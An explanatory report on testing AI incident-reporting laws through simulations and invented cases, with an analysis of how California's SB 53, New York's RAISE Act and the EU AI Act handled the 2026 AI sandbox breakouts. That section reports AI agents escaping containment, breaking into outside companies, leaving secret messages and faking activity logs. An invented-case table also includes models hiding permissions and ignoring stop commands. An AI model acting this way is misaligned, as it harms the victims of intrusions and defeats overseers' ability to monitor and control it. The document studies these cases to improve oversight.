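# Testing AI oversight rules by simulation before incidents occur

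## What it means to test a rule by simulation

To test a rule by simulation is to apply a proposed regulation to invented firms and events before it applies to real ones. Governments have long used simulations in transport, public health and economics, as Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) note in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*. The practice is young in AI oversight, where it appeals because rules must be written before most of the incidents they are meant for have been seen. A legislature or agency that wants AI developers to report harmful incidents must decide in advance what counts as an incident, who must report it, how soon, and what the regulator may do next. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) lists as an open question which information a report must contain and which should be optional when the incident involves AI agents, which are systems that carry out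 tasks with little human direction. A regulator can first try a draft rule on made-up cases, though how far it should trust the result depends on the question it used the simulation to answer.

### One incident, six parts

A simulated regime is a model of a rule in operation. It has six parts: the rule, the firms under it, the incident stream, the detection chain, the regulator's response and a score. The following case illustrates all six, using fictional names and numbers.

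Suppose the draft rule requires a developer to file a report with the regulator within 72 hours of learning that its AI system has caused serious injury or interrupted an essential service. The phrases "serious injury" and "interrupted an essential service" form the reporting threshold, the legal definition of which incidents a developer must report.

A hypothetical developer is an invented AI company with stated capabilities, costs and incentives. The developer in this simulation, Brackwater, sells an agent that manages hospital appointments. It employs two compliance lawyers and expects to lose a tenth of its customers if an incident becomes public.

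The incident stream is a sequence of harmful or near-harmful events, each with a date, a type and a severity. In one entry, dated 3 March, Brackwater's agent is told to clear a backlog and cancels 400 appointments at a hospital. The severity is three out of four.

The regulator learns of an event through a detection chain, in which somebody has to notice the event, judge it reportable and report it. Hospital clerks see the empty diary on 4 March and blame a colleague. On 9 March a Brackwater engineer finds the real cause in the logs, and the 72 hours begin. One of the lawyers then reads the draft rule. The firm knows of no injury, and the lawyer thinks the agent "interrupted" nothing because the hospital never closed, so Brackwater files no report.

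The regulator does not act because it knows nothing about the first incident. On 20 March the same agent cancels another 400 appointments at a second hospital. If the draft is changed to "interrupts or degrades" and the case is run again, the regulator receives a report on 12 March and orders Brackwater to suspend the agent's power to cancel appointments, which prevents the second incident. Real laws leave the regulator's response more open than this example does. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that the European Union's AI Act explicitly requires authorities to respond to serious incidents with high-risk systems, but leaves intervention against the most capable general-purpose models to the European Commission's discretion. Anyone who simulates the Act therefore has to decide what the Commission would do.

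The last step is to score the runs. The first run ends with two incidents, 800 cancelled appointments and no report. The second ends with one incident, 400 cancellations and one report, but it also brings losses from the suspension and many trivial reports about "degraded" services that the regulator's staff must read. Which wording is better depends on how much weight those trivial reports get, and the people who design the test have to choose that weight.

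### Three uses that need different evidence

The first run exposed a gap in the draft. To do so, the incident only had to be possible, and the lawyer's reading only had to be one that a competent lawyer might defend. It does not matter how often such incidents happen or whether Brackwater resembles any existing company, because one counterexample is enough to show the gap. The same method finds contradictions. If another clause forbids developers to disclose hospital data without a consent that takes ten days to obtain, no firm can meet the 72-hour deadline with a full report.

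To explore how a rule might misfire, the modeller varies the firms, the incidents and the regulator over many runs and looks for conditions under which the rule fails or does damage. The results have the form "if firms respond like this, the rule fails like that", so the mechanisms have to be believable even where the numbers are guesses. The standard account is *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992), published by RAND, an American policy research institute. It separates predictive models, which researchers can check by experiment, from exploratory ones, which they cannot. A run of an exploratory model is an experiment on the model itself. It can show the consequences of an assumption that looks harmless, but the analyst has to establish by other means that the insight applies to the world. Bankes therefore advised using several simple models instead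 of one large one, and building arguments that hold despite the uncertainty. One such argument assumes the conditions most favourable to the rule. If a regulator would miss half of all serious incidents even with perfectly honest firms, the draft is inadequate however honest real firms are.

Forecasting a rule's effects in numbers is the most demanding use. Suppose 40 incidents like Brackwater's occur each year. The expected number of reports is

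40 × (chance of being noticed) × (chance of being judged reportable) × (chance of being reported).

With chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the answer is about 11. But if nobody has measured those chances and each could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, the answer could be anywhere between 1 and 29. The gap in the wording exists across that whole range, so the model is useful for finding the gap but not for forecasting the number. Better measurement would only partly help, because firms may behave differently once the rule is in force, an objection economists call the Lucas critique.

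Calling a model "valid" therefore makes sense only for a stated purpose. Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, says that developers must establish a model's validity for each question it is meant to answer. They should also set a numerical accuracy requirement before they start building the model or early in the process, unless the model only explores qualitative behaviour.

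In practice, people confuse these uses. Bankes warned that models can lend an "illusion of analytic certainty" to problems that nobody understands well, and Luo and colleagues add that a provisional result, once it enters the policy record, can become the baseline for later models. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, thinks that simulations built on language models make the confusion worse. A user poses a scenario, reads a fluent story in reply and judges whether it seems plausible, instead of doing the useful work of comparing many runs under varied conditions. Chen's evidence for this is indirect, mainly a finding that people reason more shallowly when they question a chatbot, but the worry seems reasonable because a story about Brackwater is easier to remember than a range from 1 to 29.

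### Verification, validation, calibration and backtest

Verification means checking that a simulation does what its designers intended. In the example, the 72 hours should start on 9 March, when Brackwater learns what happened. If a programmer starts the clock on 3 March by mistake, the program will mark the report of 12 March as six days late. Following a single event through the program step by step would expose the error. This technique, which Sargent lists as "traces", requires no knowledge of real hospitals.

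Validation means checking that a simulation resembles the real system closely enough for its purpose. A regulator could show the simulated lawyer's decision to practising compliance lawyers and ask whether they would have decided the same way. That may be enough for exploration. For a forecast, the regulator would also have to compare simulated reporting delays with real ones. Sargent regards the possibility of collecting data on the real system as the most important factor in validation, but a regulator has data mainly on the incidents that reached it.

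Calibration means setting a model's numbers so that its output matches known data. Say the regulator received 11 reports last year. The chances used above reproduce that figure, but so do others. Now let the regulator rewrite the threshold so clearly that firms judge every incident they notice to be reportable:

| | Noticed | Judged reportable | Reported | Reports a year, old wording | Reports a year, new wording |
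|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 22 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 11 | 36 |

Both models fit the past equally well. They disagree widely about the one change the regulator wants to test.

A backtest compares what a model would have predicted with what then happened. The regulator could freeze its model with the information available at the end of one year, predict the next year's reports and then count them. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on real policies in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*. They collected 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses, gave language models evidence dated before each decision, and asked whether the policy would pass, whom it would affect and who would gain or lose. They tested predictions of passage on 99 bills with known outcomes, using balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on bills that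 passed and bills that failed. Predicting passage only from whether a bill was a US federal bill scored 0.86. A language model given the bill's text scored 0.80, or 0.89 when it was also given a record of earlier events. A version that combined several agents scored 0.96, but it used models whose training came after 64 percent of the bills, so their training data may have included some of the outcomes. Le and colleagues do not treat these scores as a fully controlled test of forecasting.

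The study shows why any backtest should check whether the model beats a crude guess and whether the answers were really hidden. But a model that predicts which bills pass may be bad at predicting whether they work, which the study does not address. Luo and colleagues raise the deeper objection that nobody can observe the outcome of a policy that was never tried. For example, past records might show how many reports were filed under a rule that said "interrupts", but not how many would have been filed that year if the rule had said "interrupts or degrades". Comparing two countries whose rules are worded differently is a partial substitute, though the countries will differ in other ways too.

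### Four methods

Four kinds of test can fill in the six parts, and each supplies the firms' behaviour differently. A supervisory stress test is a regulator's calculation of how firms would fare in a hypothetical bad scenario, and regulators often use the result to set requirements. An agent-based model is a computer model in which many separate actors follow rules, and their interactions produce the overall outcome. Its builders must anticipate and write down every factor in a decision, which *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) describes as a bottleneck. Language-model agents are simulated actors whose decisions a large language model writes. According to *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), they can interpret context and keep a memory, whereas older agents applied explicit rules or probabilities. In a human exercise, people play the firms and the regulator, often around a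 table. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) reports policy-makers' view that such exercises handle interdependent actions poorly.

### Proposals for AI, and what exists

Hugo Roger Paz of the National University of Tucumán in Argentina makes the broadest case for simulating AI rules, in two papers from December 2025. In the white paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, he calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and says its value lies in revealing side effects and adaptive responses, not in prediction. In the companion paper, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, he proposes a "policy simulation laboratory", an agent-based model with several types of developer and user, a market around them, draft rules that change their costs and constraints, and measures of intended and unintended effects. The laboratory would show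 which rules strengthen each other, which conflict, and when a rule increases the harm it targets. Paz also observes that the EU drew up its AI Act through consultation, impact assessment and legal analysis, without simulating how firms would adapt, and finds the same omission in the main American and OECD frameworks.

The evidence for the proposal comes from Paz's earlier model of student dropout in engineering programmes at one Argentine university. In the model, some combinations of reforms lengthened the time to a degree without reducing dropout, which is the sort of side effect a regulator would like to know about in advance. It is unclear whether the method carries over to AI. Paz concedes that data on AI are sparser and more commercially sensitive, that AI companies can influence the rule-maker, and that the AI version is a template nobody has implemented.

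Both papers illustrate the idea with firms that split one regulated system into components, each too minor to trigger the rule. Paz expects a simulation to reveal this incentive before the rule takes effect. It may, but a modeller who gives firms the option of splitting their systems has already thought of the loophole. The simulation would be more useful for estimating how expensive compliance must become before firms gain by splitting, and which firms would gain.

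Other researchers have built parts of such a laboratory. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) had language-model agents play regulators, developers and users in a game, and *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) added commentators who investigate developers' claims. The players have only broad choices. In the second game, for example, the regulator either trusts developers to regulate themselves or demands verification before deployment. The games contain no legal text, so they can't be used to test a rule's wording.

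Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, search for good combinations of policies. For political manipulation by AI they had 31 possible measures, which allow more than two billion combinations. A genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly recombines the better candidates, looks for sets that score highly on

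F = αM − βC + γD,

where M is the reduction in harm, C the cost as experts judge it, D the support of lay people for the measures, and α, β and γ are weights that the policy analyst chooses. To obtain M, a language model rewrites a short story about the harm as if the policies were in force, and a model tuned to lay people's ratings scores both versions for severity and for the number of people affected. M therefore measures perceived harm, as Barnett and colleagues stress. In terms of the six parts, their method has rules and a score but no firms that decide anything and no detection chain. They intend it to help policymakers choose which options to examine more closely.

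*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to simulating a complete oversight regime. Its model contains six AI developers, an evaluator that publishes test scores, a regulator, funders, news media and 51 groups of customers, and it runs for 40 simulated months. Incidents have four levels of severity, from minor (50 percent of incidents) to critical (7 percent), and the regulator responds with increasingly strong measures. In one run, a critical incident caused the market leader to lose 36 percentage points of market share in a single month, and the regulator ordered an audit five months later. Dave and colleagues rate each structural assumption as calibrated, anchored or stipulated, so readers can see which ones are simply the modelers' choices. They present the model as a tool for experiments rather than forecasts.

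However, they built it to study whether AI tests should keep their questions secret. They only sketch mandatory disclosure and audits of safety commitments, as features a user could add. Developers cannot enter or leave the market, and a single jurisdiction covers the whole world, so none can escape a rule by moving. Customers, funders and the regulator can also see incidents in the month they occur. To test a reporting duty on this model, a regulator would first have to add a way for incidents to stay hidden.

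## Does the rule's wording cover the incident? Invented cases and the AI breakouts of 2026

A regulator can find a gap like the one in Brackwater's case without a computer. Someone invents a few dozen incidents, briefly states the facts of each, and marks the ones the regulator would want to know about. They should do this before anyone reads the draft rule, so that its wording does not influence the marks. Two or more lawyers then separately decide whether the rule requires a report for each incident, and note the words they relied on. The result is a miss if the regulator wanted a report that the rule does not require, and a needless report if the rule requires one that the regulator has no use for. Where the lawyers disagree, the wording is unclear, and a firm that does not want to report can choose the reading that lets it stay silent.

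Changing one fact at a time also helps. Suppose an agent enters another company's servers and the lawyers agree that no report is due. If their answer changes when the case also includes a broken arm, the rule depends on injury. The lawyers should go through the whole list again after every redraft, because a phrase that fixes one miss may require needless reports in other cases. The counts don't show how often such incidents happen, because the list's authors chose the cases.

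In 2026, AI systems broke out of test environments and entered the computers of outside organisations. Those events tested the wording of several real laws.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose AI models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All three laws require reports of a "critical safety incident". The statute's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, makes any of these events reportable:

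- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

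A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

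The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition almost word for word but set shorter deadlines.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises those models (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). The term covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report a breakout.

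| Law | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours after the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Signed on 6 July 2026; most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027 |
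| EU, AI Act | Without undue delay | In force |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three state laws give the developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. California exempts incident reports made to the state from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, once a year.

### The breakouts of 2026

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had breached its systems. Days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said its own models had done it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models got out, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the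 test, and broke in. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". This is clearly right for most of the definition, since nobody reported a death, an injury or damage anywhere near $1 billion.

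The clause on deception is harder to dismiss, because faked activity logs look like deception of the developer. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit such deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, though KQED takes the exclusion to cover it. A lawyer for the company could reply that the logs did not demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the statute does not define "materially". Snow also spoke before METR, a non-profit research organisation, published its investigation in late August. Careful lawyers could therefore disagree about whether the clause covers the best-known AI incident of the year.

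They might also disagree about when the clock would have started. In California it starts when a developer discovers the incident, but in New York and Illinois it could start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but it limited the outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own test. Invented incidents therefore need to include dates as well as a description of what happened.

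California's attorney general took another route, opening an investigation into OpenAI and suing the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are, and that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

In Europe, OpenAI did report the breach. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and had opened an investigation by mid-October, but Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all, because the breach arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Under the European Commission's guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance is not binding.

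An OpenAI agent also breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovering the breach, by emailing a general public inbox. The breach was in the news by 23 September, and OpenAI later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner. A month's delay would have been about twice the limit under SB 53, if that law had covered the incident, and about ten times the limit under the 72-hour rules.

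Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Better definitions would not solve the problem this case raises, because the state laws place the duty to report on the developer and start the clock when the developer learns of the incident. An outside laboratory that notices an incident first may use the channel open to the public, but has no duty to report unless it is itself a frontier developer.

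Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Meta and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed breakouts in which their AI systems had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' working systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. It also did not cover a May incident, undisclosed until Reuters reported it, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. An earlier case at Anthropic was more ambiguous. In April a researcher asked an early version of its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went beyond the request by working out a way to reach the wider internet.

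New York and Illinois could not require reports of any of these events because their laws were not yet in force. Both states will apply essentially the same definition from January, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it. In the EU, the Medicare, Gemini and Anthropic incidents raise the same doubt as the Hugging Face breach. Unless one of the listed harms also occurred, whether they count as serious incidents depends on the non-binding guidance.

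### Eight invented incidents

The table below applies two laws to eight invented incidents. The results for SB 53 also apply to the New York and Illinois laws, which share its definition. Every model in these incidents is a frontier model, and every developer is subject to both laws.

The last column shows the effect of a possible change to SB 53. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI proposed this as a definition of what to monitor, but the table uses it as an extra ground for a report under SB 53.

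| Invented incident | Report wanted? | SB 53 | EU AI Act | SB 53 plus OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes a test and copies another company's unreleased source code. | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| A model escapes a test and obtains a working password for another company's server. An engineer disconnects it before it logs in. | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Thieves copy a model's weights. Nobody has used them yet. | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
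| During ordinary work a model gives itself new permissions and edits a log to hide this from its developer. | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| An agent ignores a command to stop, and a warehouse worker loses a hand. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent at a water company misreads a sensor and cuts off a city for two days. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $40 million. | Yes | No | Yes | No |
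| A bank agrees to be the target of a hacking evaluation, and the model gets in. | No | No | No | Yes |
| A shop's agent gives 300 customers the wrong delivery date. | No | No | No | No |

The regulator wanted to know about six incidents. California's SB 53 clearly requires a report of one, misses four, and is unclear on the faked log. The EU Act requires reports of two, misses two, and is unclear on two. OpenAI's wording would reduce SB 53's misses from four to two but would also require one needless report. It would cover the near miss because it includes the word "could".

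The stolen weights are the most surprising miss. SB 53 has a clause written for that event, but it applies only after somebody has died or been injured, which is too late for a warning to be much use. A drafter could delete that condition, but the rule would then also cover an employee who opens the weights on the wrong laptop, so that case should be added to the list before the lawyers read the new version. The needless report is easier to remove. Adding "without the third party's permission" to OpenAI's phrase excludes the bank and still covers every incident the regulator wanted.

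The warehouse accident is reportable because someone lost a hand, but according to the state, an attack by hundreds of agents on another company was not reportable. If the agents' escape had caused a single injury at a hospital, it would have become reportable, even though the models would have been no more capable or harder to control. An agency concerned only with catastrophes might reasonably prefer to hear about the attack and leave the warehouse accident to a workplace safety inspector. That agency would fill in the second column differently, and SB 53 would score worse.

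New York's drafters seem to have considered at least one such borderline case. Their Act states that a fall in share value does not count as damage to property, so if a breach cut the victim's market value by $2 billion, that loss would not meet the $1 billion threshold.

### Could a drafter have written the missing case?

Inventing a breakout is easy in December 2026, but the exercise would have been useful to California only if someone could have written the case in 2025, before the event.

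The statute is the best evidence that somebody could have invented the missing case beforehand. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. It requires large developers to plan for models that circumvent oversight while in use inside the company, and it requires incident reports to include whether internal use was involved. The drafters had therefore imagined an event much like the Hugging Face breach, but they made it reportable only if it involved casualties, enormous damage or deception that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. A writer could have produced the missing case by removing the casualties from that event.

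The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed had broader wording. According to Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*, it gave developers 72 hours to report incidents that showed evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An incident could meet that test even if no one had been hurt, so the test arguably covered hundreds of agents leaving a test environment and breaking into another company. In California, a 2025 press release on the State Senate's website described SB 53 as requiring reports of "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", without mentioning injury. Comparing that summary with the enacted definition would have shown that the definition was narrower.

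Statements made after the event deserve less weight. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED about working there on what happens when models become able to cheat their way through the infrastructure they run on. State senator Scott Wiener believes SB 1047, the stricter bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and was running for Congress at the time.

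It is harder to find an explicit warning from before July 2026 that the incident definition was too narrow. A California State Assembly analysis of July 2025 called SB 53 "narrower than its predecessor", and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened it. Both comments were about the bill as a whole rather than its incident definition.

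On balance, the hindsight objection fails for the breakout itself but is stronger for the details. A drafter in 2025 might well have missed the outside laboratory in the Gemini case or the month of silence in the Medicare case. The drafter would also have written many incidents that never happened, but that does not matter when the aim is only to find gaps.

### A narrow threshold may have been the aim

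Legislators may have known what they were leaving out. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. New York certainly replaced its broader trigger deliberately. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. The compromise adopted much of the Californian text.

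There are good reasons for such a choice. A high threshold spares a small office from reading hundreds of trivial reports, and a common definition lets a developer follow one procedure in several states. The choice may also have been necessary to pass any law at all, since Newsom had already vetoed one bill, and KQED reports that the next one passed only after its supporters softened it to overcome industry resistance.

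The threshold fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. In SB 53's findings, the legislature says that timely reports let the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement the law, describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks to guide later policy. A reporting duty that begins, in most cases, only after injury or catastrophe will generate little evidence in time to prevent the first disaster. The summer's breakouts were evidence of this kind, and the state learned what it did about them from voluntary disclosures and its own investigation.

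The provisions for updating SB 53 have a similar gap. Newsom's spokesperson defended the law as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Each year, California's Department of Technology must advise whether to revise the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law covers. It does not have to review the definition of "critical safety incident", which determines which events those companies must report. In New York and Illinois, agencies must publish annual reports, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively, with any recommended updates to the whole Act.

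A table of invented cases could have shown legislators the consequence of their choice before they voted, in a line such as "AI breaks into another company, nobody hurt, no report". Some might have accepted that consequence in exchange for a law that the governor would sign, and the table could not have shown that such a deliberate choice was wrong.

### What California proposed in November

On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations that would change much more than the definition. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and expanded incident reporting. Companies would need verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency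 and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

A bill will have to define "expanded incident reporting", and companies with a stake in the definition will offer wording. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thinks OpenAI's request could help it keep its lead, because competitors may be less able to absorb the cost of stronger safeguards. That is a reason to test OpenAI's wording on cases it did not have in mind, such as the stolen weights and the water company.

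The same caution applies to the state's own drafters. Any definition written in 2027 will cover the Hugging Face breach, because everyone involved will check that it does. In a harder test, one group would invent new incidents and keep them from the drafters until the wording is finished.

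## Building a stream of incidents: rates, severity and missing reports

A list of invented cases can show which incidents a rule would miss, but not how many reports the regulator should expect in a year or whether a year with few reports is good news. To answer those questions, a modeller needs a stream of dated incidents and a detection chain that removes the ones nobody reports.

### From incidents to reports

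The usual starting point is a Poisson process, a model in which events happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. Suppose Brackwater, the invented maker of hospital agents, and its competitors together cause an average of 12 incidents a year. To generate the stream, a program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and sets the wait until the next incident at −ln(u)/12 years. A draw of 0.5 gives a wait of 21 days, and a draw of 0.05 gives three months. The average wait is one month, but the stream contains clusters and quiet spells that arise by chance.

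The program then draws a severity for each incident and passes it through the detection chain. In this example the chances that the firm notices an incident, judges it reportable and reports it are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. Multiplying the true rate by all three, as in the earlier forecast, gives

12 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.88 expected reports a year.

If every incident has the same chance of being reported, independently of the others, the reports also form a Poisson process, but at a lower rate. When the expected number of reports in a period is μ, the probability of exactly k reports is e^(−μ)μ^k/k!. For one quarter μ is 0.72, so the probability that the regulator receives no reports is e^(−0.72), or about 49%, even though an average quarter contains three incidents.

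The model also implies that the number of unreported incidents is independent of the number of reported ones. A regulator that knew the rate and all three chances would expect about nine unreported incidents in a year, whether it had received no reports or eight.

### What an alarm on the count can detect

Suppose the regulator investigates the whole industry whenever it receives six or more reports in a year. At the normal incident rate, this rule triggers a false alarm in about 7% of years. If the true rate doubles to 24 incidents a year, the expected number of reports rises to 5.76 and the rule triggers an investigation in about 52% of years. Lowering the threshold to five reports catches the doubling in 68% of years, but raises the false alarm rate to one year in six.

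Moving the threshold does not help with a more basic problem, which is that very different industries produce the same reports:

| Industry | True incidents a year | Noticed | Judged reportable | Reported | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 12 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.88 |
| Safer and more open | 6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.88 |
| More dangerous and more silent | 24 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.88 |

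The report counts for the three industries match in every respect, including the average, the share of empty quarters and the frequency of alarms. Another 50 years of reports would not help tell the industries apart, because the reports depend only on the product of the four numbers.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous. If the true incident rate doubles while firms become half as likely to report, the alarm still sounds in 7% of years. If a clearer definition leads lawyers to judge every noticed incident reportable, the alarm sounds in 52% of years even though the danger has not increased. A regulator that treated those alarms as evidence of misconduct would punish firms for reporting properly.

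### Where reports go missing

A duty to report can't help with an incident that the developer doesn't know about, and the 2026 breakouts show that developers can miss incidents involving their own models. Anthropic's models hacked three outside companies during tests, and according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company discovered this only when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to review its records. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, citing a Reuters story, reported that OpenAI's internal review also found further cases of agents breaching their containment. One of the sources for that story said that none of those agents was believed to have left OpenAI's network.

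The middle of the chain depends on the legal threshold, which the Hugging Face breach did not meet in California. The end depends on the firm's incentives. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) compared 11 American systems for reporting harmful events, from drug reactions to data breaches. They warn that voluntary systems may suffer from missing and incomplete reports even when the law protects people who report. The aviation system they describe, for example, protects reporters from civil liability and from some penalties, such as suspension of a flying certificate. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI mishaps, offers no formal protection.

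Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with mandatory reporting for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reporting for the rest, because a broad or vague duty can discourage reporting or overwhelm an agency with low-quality reports. In the example, a broader definition raises the chance that lawyers judge an incident reportable but may lower the chance that a useful report follows. A modeller who changes one of the example's chances should therefore have a reason for holding the others fixed.

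### Telling a safe industry from a silent one

To tell the industries in the table apart, the regulator needs a second source of incident data that doesn't depend on firms choosing to report. It can then estimate the total number of incidents with a method biologists developed to count animals. If firms report three incidents, auditors independently find four, and one incident is on both lists, the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 1 = 12. If two are on both lists, the estimate is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6.

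One year of data is weak evidence. With four audited incidents, a regulator might guess "silent" if the overlap is one or none, and "safe" otherwise. It would then wrongly call the industry with 12 incidents "safe" 24% of the time, and the industry with six incidents "silent" 34% of the time. With 40 audited incidents, collected over several years, the expected overlap is about 10 in the first industry and 19 in the second, so the two are hard to confuse.

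The estimate depends on whether auditors can find incidents that firms overlooked. If they read only the firms' own incident files, they see just the 60% of incidents that someone noticed. Firms report 40% of those, so the overlap between reports and audit findings looks large, and the estimated total is 7.2 instead of 12. Auditors therefore need access to the raw records of what the agents did. California has begun to build institutions for such audits. According to its Governor, two recently signed laws set up a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems.

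Whistleblowers can reveal incidents that a firm noticed and kept to itself. SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose a danger to public health or safety, or a violation of the law. However, Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. If most engineers who would see an incident are not protected, a lack of whistleblowers is poor evidence that there was nothing to disclose.

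Third parties can notice incidents that the developer missed, as Hugging Face did. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose reporting systems open to people and to AI agents that deal with other agents. The regulator should keep outsiders' reports separate from developers' reports. If outsiders independently report 30% of incidents, the chance that the regulator learns of an incident rises from 24% to about 47%, and the expected number of reported incidents rises from 2.88 to 5.6. An alarm set at six would then sound in about half of all normal years. Pooling the reports also hides how many incidents both groups reported, which the regulator needs to know to estimate the total number of incidents. This matters in California, where Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a single portal for developers and the public.

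### When a few incidents do most of the damage

So far every incident has counted the same. A severity distribution gives the chance that an incident exceeds a given size, and the choice that matters most is how fast this chance falls as the size grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution it falls so slowly that a few events can account for much of the total harm. A common form is the Pareto distribution. If every incident in the example costs at least $1 million, the chance that one costs more than x million is

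P(cost > x) = x^(−α),

where a smaller α means a heavier tail.

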